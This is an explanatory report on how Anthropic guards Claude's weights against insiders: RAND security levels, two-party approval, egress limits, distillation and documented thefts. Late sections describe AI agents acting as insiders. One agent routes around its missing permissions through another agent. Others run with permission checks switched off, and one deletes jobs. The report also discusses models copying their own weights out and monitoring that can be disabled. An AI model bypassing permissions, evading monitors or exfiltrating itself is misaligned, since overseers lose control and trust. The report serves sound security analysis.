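# How Anthropic's leaders and security staff weigh insider threats to model weights

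## Model weights, insiders and Anthropic's security policy

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that develops the Claude language models. Since 2023 it has held that it must guard their weights against both outside hackers and its own staff. It treats this as a matter of public safety as well as trade secrets, since a capable enough model might help someone build a biological or chemical weapon.

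### What a thief would take

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. Training adjusts billions of them, a little at a time, until the model predicts its training text well. The weights then stay fixed, and a copy of them works as well as the original. Running the model means loading the weights onto suitable chips and doing a great deal of arithmetic in the order set by the model's architecture.

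In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, explained why a thief would want a copy of a model's weights. The weights capture all the expensive parts of developing a model, including the computing power, the data and the improvements in method. Estimates at the time put the cost of training at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival reproducing the weights would have to pay for all this again, but a thief needs only a description of the architecture and enough chips to run the model. RAND estimated that running it would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights because more people know it, and a thief might infer it from the weights anyway.

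Those prices are two years old, and the sums at stake have grown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's stock market filing, put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reported a valuation of about $2 trillion at its market debut that November. These figures give an idea of the size of the business that depends on the weights, but neither is the price of the weights themselves, because someone who stole them would not get the company's customers or data centres.

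A thief also leaves the product's safeguards behind. Customers who use Claude through Anthropic's own website or programming interface send each request through machines that the company controls. Anthropic (2026), on the web page where it logs changes to its safety policy, keeps a description from October 2024 of the four layers of protection it planned to put around its more dangerous models:

- rules on who gets which kind of access;
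- classifiers, which are models that screen requests and answers as they pass;
- slower monitoring that examines the answers afterwards;
- a procedure for patching newly discovered tricks.

These layers are all outside the weights, so they don't apply to someone who runs a stolen copy on their own hardware. Anthropic can't see what that person asks the model or cut off their access. Training does put the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests into the weights, so a thief copies that too. But anyone who has the weights can train them further until the model stops refusing.

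The company cannot take back a copy of the weights once it has leaked. RAND noted that by 2024 one leading model, and perhaps a second, had already leaked permanently. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral.

The large size of model weights does favour the defender. The weights of a frontier model (one at or beyond the limit of what earlier models could do) take up terabytes, so a company has some chance of noticing or blocking a copy in progress. Algorithmic secrets, meaning unpublished training or design methods that make models better or cheaper, lack this protection. RAND's follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass some of them on.

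### Four kinds of insider

An insider is a person with authorised access to an organisation's systems. Employees are the obvious case, and a contractor with a login is another. People disagree about whether the term takes in the staff of the cloud companies whose data centres hold the weights. Insiders can cause a loss in quite different ways, and RAND's catalogue of past breaches has a real example of each:

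- An employee steals for gain. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who sold secrets to Moscow, claimed a purely financial motive.
- An employee is careless. AI researchers at Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, a leak that came to light in 2023.
- A state recruits or coerces an employee. Ana Montes, whom Cuba recruited through her objections to US policy in Central America, spied inside US intelligence for well over a decade.
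- An outsider hijacks an honest employee's account. Hackers reached the corporate vault of LastPass, a password manager, through an out-of-date media program on an employee's home computer.

Real cases can fit more than one category on the list. Hanssen wanted money, but the buyer was a foreign state. An employee may not know which category they fall into. RAND thinks people who have never dealt with spies underestimate how easily a foreign service can recruit an employee. They tend to assume that the service must win the employee over to its cause or frighten them into serving it, and that most would refuse. But a recruiter can pose as anybody and fit the story to the target: an employee who believes that AI is moving too fast might hear of a scheme to slow it down, and one who wants more openness might hear from a supposed campaigner for transparency. A recruiter can also create grounds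 for blackmail by asking for a small improper favour, such as copying one file, and later threatening to report it. The most patient services train people before they apply for the job, and since many employers look for similar things in candidates, one trained agent can apply to several of them.

A hijacked account blurs the line between insiders and hackers. The LastPass attackers were outsiders, but they used an employee's valid login, and their activity would have looked much like that employee's work to anyone reading the server logs. Checking who has logged in is therefore little help to a security team, which has to limit what any account can do, however honest its owner. Two-party control, which requires a second person to approve each request for access, hinders both an employee trying to steal and an outsider with a stolen password. RAND makes the general point that measures against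 insiders also reduce the risk from attackers who pose as them.

The overlap is a problem for any company that promises to stop hackers but not insiders. If it cannot stop an engineer who has access to the weights, it has to explain how it would stop a hacker who has taken over that engineer's laptop. It can partly answer that the hacker may lack the engineer's physical security key and knowledge of the internal systems, and cannot ask a colleague for a favour in person. How much those differences help depends on the controls, and a patient intruder can overcome some of them.

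Contractors complicate matters further because they can be hard to classify as insiders or outsiders. After reports that Anthropic was investigating unauthorised access to Mythos, one of its most capable models, a security vendor, commenting in Security Magazine, attributed the incident to "a contractor, a URL pattern, and a Day-One guess". That is the vendor's interpretation, and the investigation is still under way. Access to a model is also a much smaller loss than a copy of its weights.

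### RAND's five security levels

How much protection a company needs depends on which attackers it expects. RAND proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and defined each by the strongest attacker that a system at that level can probably stop.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Who that includes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; experienced ones who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort | Individual professional hackers; capable groups pursuing low-priority targets |
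| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The handful of operations that the strongest states put first |

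To decide what each level should require, the researchers listed 38 ways of getting at weights, from password guessing to armed break-ins, and asked experts how feasible each would be for each class of attacker. They then assigned each countermeasure to the lowest level whose attacker could plausibly use the method it counters. The levels are cumulative, and strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another. Good encryption, for example, does not help against a bribed administrator who holds the keys.

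SL3 is the first of RAND's security levels to cover insiders. RAND says explicitly that SL2 does not, and that insiders are one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. A company could patch its software promptly, encrypt its disks, train its staff and reach SL2 without any real defence against an employee who decides to copy the weights. SL3 requires the company to reduce the number of people with authorised access to the weights, and to let those who keep access work only through software that makes copying difficult. It also requires two independent layers of security, in case one fails. SL3 covers both insiders and criminal gangs because stopping either takes a comparable investment, although the measures only partly overlap. Both sets of measures are required, so a company with only the defences against gangs would not meet SL3.

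On RAND's definitions, SL3 covers an engineer with a grudge. If a foreign intelligence service backs that engineer, the threat falls under SL4 or SL5, because intelligence agencies first appear among the attackers at SL4. The measures grow more intrusive at these levels. SL4 adds occasional tests of employees' integrity and hardware that limits how fast data can leave. At SL5 nobody can access the systems unsupervised, and the rules on moving data are meant to prevent even approved staff from carrying large amounts of it out of the room. RAND judged SL5 unattainable in 2024 and expected companies to need the national security community's help to reach it. The later *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to turn the top level into detailed requirements, takes its terms from RAND's scale.

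The levels rest more on expert judgement than on measurement. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and only two insider-threat specialists. The experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, but their views varied widely on the feasibility of bribery, extortion and planted candidates. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls sharply, perhaps to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Of the issues discussed, limiting access would probably place the greatest burden on a company whose researchers work with the weights every day.

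### The Responsible Scaling Policy and the people behind it

RAND meant its levels to fit alongside the voluntary safety policies that AI companies were starting to publish, and Anthropic's was among the earliest. The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sets out how the company will manage catastrophic risks from its models. The first version dates from September 2023 and the current one, 3.3, from May 2026. Through version 2, the policy was built around AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which were sets of safeguards that grew stricter as models became more dangerous. As Anthropic describes it, once a model reached certain capability thresholds, for example in helping to make weapons of mass destruction, the company had to move up to the ASL-3 Security Standard, which protects the weights, or to the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, which guards against misuse of the product. (ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 belong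 to different scales, and the RSP has its own classes of insiders.) Under version 2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes to the policy, and the board of directors approved them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust is a separate body that appoints directors, among them Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. Since April 2026 it has also been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. Mowshowitz reads the stock market filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

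Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and a co-founder, according to the company's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). He has warned publicly about theft and, as chief executive, has also had a formal role in what the company promises to do about it.

According to Databricks' conference biography *Jason Clinton*, Clinton joined Anthropic in April 2023 as its first chief information security officer (CISO), the executive in charge of protecting a company's systems and data. Clinton had spent more than a decade at Google, most recently defending the infrastructure of the Chrome browser against advanced persistent threats, which are well-resourced intruders, often working for states, who stay inside a network for a long time. RAND thanked Clinton and other experts for contributing to the 2024 study, but cautioned that not all of them support everything in it.

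Clinton is no longer Anthropic's CISO. Hill's *Anthropic Expands Security Team With CISO Hire From Netflix* reported that the company gave the post to Vitaly Gudanets, who had been CISO of Netflix for nearly four years and had earlier spent over a decade at Google. Gudanets is the most recent CISO named in press reports. The Stack reported that Clinton would stay on as deputy, and Clinton still had that title in July 2026, when Anthropic published *Zero risk isn't the job* (2026). Both rank below the chief technology officer, Rahul Patil, whose remit includes security. The date of a remark by Clinton matters because Clinton made the earlier ones as head of security and the later ones as deputy.

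## Whom Amodei and Clinton expect to steal from Anthropic

Clinton has said that criminals, terrorists and states would want Anthropic's technology, while Amodei has mostly named China. Both have been less specific about who would do the copying. A government could hack into the company, recruit an employee or plant one, and each method calls for different defences.

### Clinton's 2023 interview

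In late 2023, about nine months into the job, Clinton gave an interview to VentureBeat, a technology news site. Anthropic then had roughly 300 employees, and his small team handled everything from data security to physical security. He guessed that he spent almost half his time protecting "that one file", the terabyte-sized file of Claude's weights, and said it also got the largest share of the company's security resources.

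Clinton gave non-proliferation as the reason. He said Anthropic worried much more about a powerful technology reaching someone malicious or irresponsible than about losing valuable intellectual property, which some people assumed was its main concern. The attackers in VentureBeat's account are opportunistic criminals, terrorist groups and well-resourced state operations. Disgruntled employees, whom RAND groups with criminal gangs at SL3, are not among them. Employees appear only as researchers eager to get new work out, whom the security team had to help without letting the weights leak. Insider threats were already a known concern, since OpenAI had said in October 2023 that it was investing in safeguards against them. But Clinton may have mentioned them in remarks that the journalist left out.

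Others in the same article doubted that weights needed so much protection. William Falcon, head of the software company Lightning AI, thought it was already too late because free models were plentiful and people knew how to train more. Clinton agreed that the open models available then did not pose the biggest risks, and thought it made sense for governments to regulate frontier models first.

### Amodei on Chinese espionage

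Amodei spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American foreign-policy think tank, in March 2025. In the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, the moderator asks what Anthropic has recommended to the White House. Amodei listed three security measures. The first was export controls on chips, which he called the most important policy for national security in any field. The second was government testing of models. The third was help against industrial espionage, which he said China was known for carrying out on a large scale. He was thinking particularly of algorithmic secrets, and said "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was sure that "folks" were trying to steal them, and thought they "may be succeeding".

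Amodei's word "folks" could mean hackers, recruited employees or planted job candidates, and he didn't say which he meant or rank them. He gave no example of a theft, so his claim that they "may be succeeding" is a suspicion.

The price he put on a secret is easier to explain. Amodei said in the same talk that better methods were cutting the cost of a model of any given capability about fourfold a year, and that companies were approaching training runs of $10 billion. At that scale, a method that saves one per cent is worth $100 million.

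A month earlier Amodei had spoken in more detail about theft by states to Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast. Schneider reminded him of an old remark that a state would get the weights if stealing them was its top priority. Amodei replied that keeping states away from the most powerful models for two years would be "quite challenging" but possible with help from the US government, with its counterintelligence services, and from the models themselves, which were improving at cybersecurity.

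Amodei chose two years because he thought it was the longest lead over China that the United States could hope for. He wanted to spend part of it, perhaps six months, making the models safe, and a theft could take that time away. He thought a theft would not erase the whole lead, because a rival could run a stolen model without much difficulty but would find it much harder to build the next one from it. The original developer would have tuned the model for its own machines.

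Anthropic was not yet ready for such a thief. Amodei told Schneider that the company was at ASL-2, which he called strong but fairly ordinary security for a technology company. ASL-3 was meant to stop capable non-state attackers, and only ASL-4 and ASL-5 were meant to stop states. Amodei did not mention insiders in his request to the government, but it could cover them, since counterintelligence services look for recruited employees as well as hackers. He also did not treat nationality as a warning sign. When Schneider asked what Chinese nationals studying in the West should make of his views, Amodei said that Anthropic welcomed talent from around the world and that his concern was with authoritarian government.

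The company put its requests in writing on 6 March 2025. Anthropic (2025), in a submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked the government to:

- set up classified and unclassified channels through which AI companies and intelligence agencies could share warnings;
- make foreign AI development a top priority for intelligence collection;
- speed up security clearances for people in the industry;
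- write new physical and cyber security standards for the clusters of chips that train and run models;
- write standards for confidential computing, which keeps weights encrypted even while a chip is using them;
- reward better security through government purchasing.

This list does not include insiders. The closest item is on clearances, which involve background checks, but Anthropic proposed them so that its employees could work with the government more easily, rather than as a way to screen employees.

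Some authoritarian governments were offering AI companies cheap energy, and the submission also warned that weights stored in those countries might be open to theft or coercion. Amodei made the same point at the CFR, imagining a host country that changes sides and keeps the data centre, which would give it the weights without a spy in San Francisco. Anthropic later said that many recommendations in the administration's AI Action Plan reflected its submission.

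### Why a short secret is harder to guard than the weights

A company has some chance of noticing the theft of Clinton's one file because the file is so large. Amodei's $100 million secrets are much smaller, so their theft is harder to notice. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) said that researchers often carry such secrets in their heads from one employer or country to another. Helen Toner is the interim head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

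Limits on how fast data can leave the servers will not stop an employee from leaking a paragraph they remember. The company can share such information with fewer people and choose them more carefully, but that makes research harder, because researchers make progress by discussing their results.

It may also be unclear whether anyone has stolen anything. Researchers who change jobs cannot forget what they know, and employers hire them for their experience. Lohn (2026), in testimony to a US commission on relations with China, listed poaching talented people for their specialised knowledge among China's ways of acquiring technology, and gave the Thousand Talents recruitment programme as an example. Toner proposed more closely vetting and monitoring the people who handle the most sensitive secrets. State employment law may discourage this, so Toner suggested that Congress consider removing the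 obstacles. The testimony also warned against broad measures aimed at immigrants, because foreign nationals contribute so much to American AI.

A training secret is less useful to a thief than the weights, because the thief still has to train a model with it. Training takes large numbers of the chips that the United States tries to keep from China.

### Copying Claude through customer accounts

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude through distillation. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions, which requires neither an insider nor a break-in. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three companies held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Companies also distill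 their own models legitimately to make cheaper versions.

Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China, and it says the three firms went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of other customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produced worked examples for training. MiniMax sent most of the traffic, over 13 million exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

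Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. Its post describes this evidence but does not include it. TechInformed reported at the time that none of the three companies had responded. In July 2026, according to NDTV, White House science office director Michael Kratsios made a similar accusation, saying that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop its own K3 model. China's commerce ministry replied that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

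Distillation does not involve taking a model's weights. Toner told the senators that nobody can steal a whole model this way, though it can speed up or replace some stages of building a rival one. How much it helps is disputed. Anthropic wrote that the rapid advances of these labs depended "in significant part" on what they had extracted from American models. Toner saw strong evidence that the copying happens but thought public information did not show how much it mattered. Toner considered it unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies kept up and called their engineers "genuinely innovative".

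In a statement on open-weight models that Anthropic published in July 2026, Amodei took a position close to the company's. He wrote that distillation could not bring China level with the United States but could bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. He also called the Chinese Communist Party "clearly the most capable threat" among authoritarian governments that might build superior AI and use it for military domination or repression, not among possible thieves. He proposed tighter controls on chips, action against distillation and compulsory safety testing. Distillation had replaced espionage, which was on his list at the CFR sixteen months earlier. The statement does not discuss theft by employees.

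Anthropic also cites these threats as a reason for export controls on chips. It told the White House in 2025 that the theft of even one frontier model could seriously harm export controls, because the thief would get a model trained on chips it was not allowed to buy. In 2026 it wrote that distillation attacks "reinforce the rationale for export controls", since copying on that scale also requires advanced chips. Export controls would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. In response to a related accusation, that Anthropic wanted to ban open-weight models to protect its business, Amodei said that the company had never advocated a ban and that protecting American companies from competition "has never been my goal".

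In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues, but thinks Amodei has asserted more than demonstrated that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. This objection concerns how much a theft would matter. Breaches and court cases are better evidence of whether thefts happen than anyone's motives are.

### Thefts that have come to light

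Toner gave the senators three examples, each with a different route:

- In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how it develops its technology.
- In 2022 and 2023 Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied large amounts of confidential material, much of it about the company's AI chips.
- In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American AI companies.

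A company would have been exposed to Ding if it had prepared only for hackers, and through Mercor if it had watched only its own staff and systems. None of the three cases involved the weights of a frontier model. An outsider can also acquire an employee's access. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) describes how a security start-up took control of two OpenAI employees' accounts that July.

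The number of known thefts is a poor guide to the total, because a company can report only the thefts it notices. Lohn pointed out that AI developers are often young companies with little experience of sophisticated espionage. Amodei's suspicion that thieves may be succeeding is therefore plausible, but public evidence isn't enough to confirm it for Anthropic.

The Ding case is the best documented example of an insider. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), prosecutors said that Ding joined Google in 2019 and began stealing three years later, while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. He took thousands of pages on the hardware and software that Google uses to train large models. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Economic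 espionage, unlike stealing trade secrets, requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government.

On 20 August the judge threw out all seven espionage convictions and let the other seven stand. According to the ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that he meant to give it the secrets. At most the evidence suggested that he had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reported a sentence of one year less a day, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. The theft counts had carried up to ten years each. Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*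 (2026) reported that the United States imposed sanctions in October on five Chinese entities with ties to Ding, who is appealing against the remaining convictions.

An employee of a leading AI company stole valuable secrets while Chinese business was courting him, much as Amodei has warned. In an 11-day trial, the prosecution did not prove that he did it for the Chinese state. A security team can act on much less than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a criminal court requires. But an employer trying to judge in advance whether someone is working for a government would also have far less evidence than the court had. This is a difficulty for Anthropic, which in its May 2025 policy excludes state-compromised insiders (people whom a government has recruited, planted or coerced) from the thieves it promises to stop.

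## How Anthropic limits and watches staff access to the weights

An employer can limit what any one employee is able to take, even if it cannot tell which of its staff work for a foreign government. Anthropic's main way of doing this is two-party control. On 25 July 2023, three months after Clinton joined, the company argued in *Frontier Model Security* that AI developers needed such control.

### Two-party control

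Under this rule no employee has standing access. Anyone who needs to use a sensitive system asks a colleague, gives a business reason and gets temporary access. Anthropic wanted the rule to cover every system involved in developing, training, hosting or deploying frontier models. It cited the most secure vaults, which open only for two people with two keys, and standards in manufacturing, food, medicine and financial technology that call for more than one reviewer. Anthropic said large technology companies already used the method widely against insiders and advanced attackers, and that a young AI company could adopt it too.

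Anthropic also wanted governments to make two-party control a condition of their contracts with AI companies and cloud providers. A 2021 executive order had led to similar conditions for software suppliers, who invested heavily to keep their federal business. Many AI developers rent their computers from American cloud providers, so Anthropic expected conditions on those providers to work much like market-wide regulation and to arrive sooner. At the time, Anthropic was still adding the controls to its own systems.

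By May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had automated the process for access to the weights. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a request works like this:

1. The employee logs in with a physical security key, which a remote hacker with a stolen password does not have.
2. The employee gives a justification for needing the weights.
3. A second person approves the request at the time it is made.
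4. The access expires automatically after a limited period.

An engineer who wants to copy the weights must therefore first give a colleague a plausible reason for needing access. A hacker who has taken over the engineer's laptop must do the same, which is why Anthropic says that the compromise of any one account is less likely to expose the weights. Because access expires, the security team also has fewer active permissions to monitor at any moment.

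Requiring a colleague to approve access doesn't stop two employees who act together. It also doesn't stop an employee who has a genuine reason for access and then misuses it, since the colleague may never see what happens after approving the request. Approval can become careless too, because a colleague who has approved many honest requests has little reason to check the next one closely.

Anthropic has seen this happen with Claude Code, its programming agent, which usually asks the user before it runs an unfamiliar command. In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), the company wrote that this check seemed weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. It thought this was probably because people stop being careful when almost none of their reviews turn up anything malicious. Approvers may take more care over requests for the weights, which are presumably rarer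 and more serious than requests to run a command.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the company the rule covers. The 2023 proposal covered every system around a frontier model. The 2025 account describes requests for the weights, and the February 2026 account adds "other sensitive resources" without naming them. Anthropic redacted a footnote on the subject. In May 2025 it also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks, so some people or systems could get around some of its controls at that time.

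### Limits on how fast data can leave

Two-party control was one of more than 100 security controls that Anthropic announced with Claude Opus 4. Most follow the practice of other security-conscious companies, but Anthropic called the egress bandwidth controls more experimental. These limit how fast data can flow out of the systems that hold the weights.

Limiting how fast data can leave a company's network makes model weights slow to steal because the files are so large. For example, if the limit were 1 megabyte a second, a 1-terabyte file would take about 11.6 days to leave. A security team that took a day to notice the unusual traffic could still block it before a tenth of the file had left. At the same rate, a 10-kilobyte description of an algorithmic secret, which is a few pages of text, would leave in a hundredth of a second.

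In practice the margin may be smaller. A thief could first shrink the file by storing the weights at lower precision, as developers often do to save memory. Going from 16 bits per number to 4 would cut the 11.6 days to 2.9, with some loss of quality. A thief could also send the file in small pieces that resemble ordinary traffic, or through several exits at once, so the limit has to apply to total outgoing traffic. The company can't set that limit at zero, because it has to send answers to customers and legitimate copies of the weights to other data centres.

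Anthropic called the controls "preliminary" when it announced them. It expected to lower the limits over time until even a thief who had broken through most of the other defences would find it very difficult to finish copying the weights before someone noticed. Setting up the controls had already forced the company to learn how data was leaving its systems, which made suspicious transfers easier to spot. In February 2026, it still claimed only that the controls made copying "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect.

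Limits on network traffic don't stop someone who has access to the machine itself, such as a cloud company's technician. Encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but a chip ordinarily has to decrypt them before it can use them, and whoever controls the machine can then read them from its memory. Confidential computing aims to prevent this by having the processor keep the weights in a protected area that the machine's administrators cannot read. Before the weights arrive, the processor sends the developer a signed description of the software it is running. The developer's system releases the decryption key only if the description matches an approved version, so an administrator who alters the software to copy the weights does not get the key.

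Confidential computing still depends on the chip having no serious flaws and on the people who approve the software. A dishonest approver could approve a version that leaks the weights, so approval needs a second person. Anthropic's February 2026 report doesn't list confidential computing among its ten notable controls, but that list isn't exhaustive, and Anthropic may use the method somewhere.

### Compartments, decoys and monitoring

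In October 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding plan for its ASL-3 security. Among other measures, the company would sort staff into clearance levels and give each role only the permissions it needs, for training techniques as well as weights. Researchers would get tools that let them work on a model without directly accessing its weights.

The plan also included decoys, such as fake model weights. No employee has a legitimate reason to open a decoy, so an alarm on one produces few false positives. Decoys work only while the thief can't tell which files are fake. An insider who knows the systems well is more likely to identify them, unless the company keeps the decoys secret from most of its staff.

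The plan also included a structured insider-threat programme to teach staff about the risk and encourage them to report it. Outside testers would play the part of a dishonest employee, and specialists would sweep the offices for listening devices. By May 2025 Anthropic reported using decoys and role-based permissions, but it did not say whether the decoys included fake weights. It described its insider programme in much less detail than its technical controls.

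These controls require staff, and in its ASL-3 standard Anthropic expected to need 5 to 10% of its employees dedicated to security. In May 2025 it put the share at 5.2%, just above the bottom of that range, and it counted "security-adjacent" roles to reach that figure.

The February 2026 report describes in more detail how Anthropic restricts and watches ordinary access. Security software monitors servers and employees' devices for both outside attackers and malicious insiders. Only company-managed, approved devices can log in to systems containing the weights, and only pre-approved programs run on them. Users of privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. The systems refuse sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, even with valid credentials. These measures mostly hinder an outsider with a stolen login, since an employee using a company laptop passes all of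 them. The cloud systems also block anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter, which restricts staff more directly.

### AI agents with company accounts

Some of the accounts that Anthropic has to watch now belong to AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own. In April 2025, while he was still CISO, Clinton expected "virtual employees" to appear on company networks within a year, with their own memories, roles, accounts and passwords, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns fully AI employees are a year away*. Companies had not yet worked out how to secure those accounts or how much of the network to open to them. He imagined an agent that runs for a couple of weeks and hacks the system that tests new code in order to finish its task. A person who did this would face punishment, but he did not know who should be responsible for the agent's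 actions.

In the guide that Anthropic published in July 2026, Clinton wrote that agents with their own accounts already worked inside the company on tasks lasting several days. He called an agent that drifts from its user's intent "indistinguishable from an insider attack", and wanted companies to govern agents as they govern people, with identities, minimal permissions and monitoring. He also thought security teams would have to react much faster. An agent can do a lot of damage in an hour, and a survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, had found that organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident.

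His main example was an agent that helps with emergencies in Anthropic's own systems. It could read production logs, post on Slack and draft documents, but it couldn't change code. In November 2025 the company moved it to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause before the responsible human arrived and asked a second agent, which could write code, to prepare a fix. A human reviewed the fix before it went live.

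Clinton took this as evidence that well-chosen limits hold even when a model does something new. The human review did hold, but the first agent had got around its lack of permissions by asking a colleague for a favour, as a human insider might. Unlike with a human employee, reviewers could at least read the agent's reasoning afterwards.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the second Risk Report, which Anthropic published on 14 August 2026, describes a later and worse incident. An employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start further agents with their permission checks switched off. One of them deleted a large number of other jobs, which is how people discovered the problem. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete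 only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the bypass, though its monitoring still does not cover some employees and some use of sensitive machines.

Nobody reported that these agents accessed the weights. The report does consider self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was unconvinced that Anthropic could reliably stop future models from doing this. Mowshowitz also read the report as implying that people no longer carry out most internal code reviews. A month earlier, Clinton had written that a human reviews all the code from the company's main coding agent, which by then produced more than half of the code that staff and agents submitted.

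### Mistakes and contractors in 2026

Anthropic's known losses in 2026 came from mistakes and from contractors. Nelson Mullins (2026), a law firm, noted that details of the Mythos model leaked in March from a data cache accidentally left open to the public. The same month, Anthropic released about 500,000 lines of Claude Code's source code through a packaging error, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms*. The code shows how the programming tool works but does not contain the model's weights.

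Limiting how fast data can leave would have done little to prevent the second leak. Half a million lines of code are perhaps 20 megabytes, which would take about 20 seconds to send at the rate in the earlier illustration. The code also left through a channel meant for sending files to the public. A second reviewer might have caught the error if they had looked at the package's contents.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which drew on the August report, a few contractors from data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, the code that lets a program call a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which was exposed for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and cut off the access within 90 minutes. The contractors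 took no weights and reached no customer data.

This may be the Mythos incident that Anthropic was already investigating in April, since both involve the same model, the same month and an outside vendor. But Bloomberg's account, which VKTR summarised, describes a contractor employee's access and a guess at the model's location, not a flaw that exposed an API key.

The August report also disclosed that about 50,000 people working for such vendors had used Anthropic's models for eleven months without the filters against biological weapons. An internal setting had turned off both the filters and the record of what they would have flagged. Only the vendors had vetted these workers, and Anthropic admitted that someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of the vendors. The workers could talk to the models but had no access to the weights. In a policy framework from June, Anthropic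 (2026) proposed treating the unauthorised removal of weights as a critical safety incident. No source reports that one has happened at the company.

### Goals for 2027

Anthropic expects theft to become harder to prevent. According to the security blogger's commentary, the August report gives three reasons. The company is adding computers at more providers, some with weaker security than others. Better models are helping attackers faster than defences are improving. And as Anthropic closes other ways of extracting Claude's abilities, such as distillation, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison. Anthropic's protections still do not cover sophisticated insiders. The public version of the report withholds caveats on six of the ten main controls.

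Anthropic sets out its plans in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it began in February 2026 and last revised on 19 October. One goal, which Anthropic calls "eyes on everything" and which is due on 1 January 2027, is to keep central records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for threats, including worrying behaviour by "insiders (both human and AI)".

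Anthropic's August figures show that its automated monitors, which check how staff and agents use Claude internally, covered only part of that use. One monitor examined a quarter of the potentially consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of some other traffic in which models used tools. Researchers then read about 50 of the most worrying cases a week. Anthropic also acknowledged that there were simple ways to disable the monitoring, and left them out of the public version. Sampling is much less likely to catch one employee who copies something once than an agent that misbehaves often.

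A second project tests how the company would work on isolated networks, which have no connection to the outside. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that it might eventually have to keep the weights on such networks and that egress limits were a step towards this. By May 2026, after early discussions, it was sceptical that isolation was feasible within one or two years. In October it reported that it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security and planned to run some models for use in isolated environments soon. Most of the effort went into measuring how much productivity staff would lose. The team did not concentrate on the corresponding physical security, which an isolated network needs because a thief who can't send the weights out may try to carry them out.

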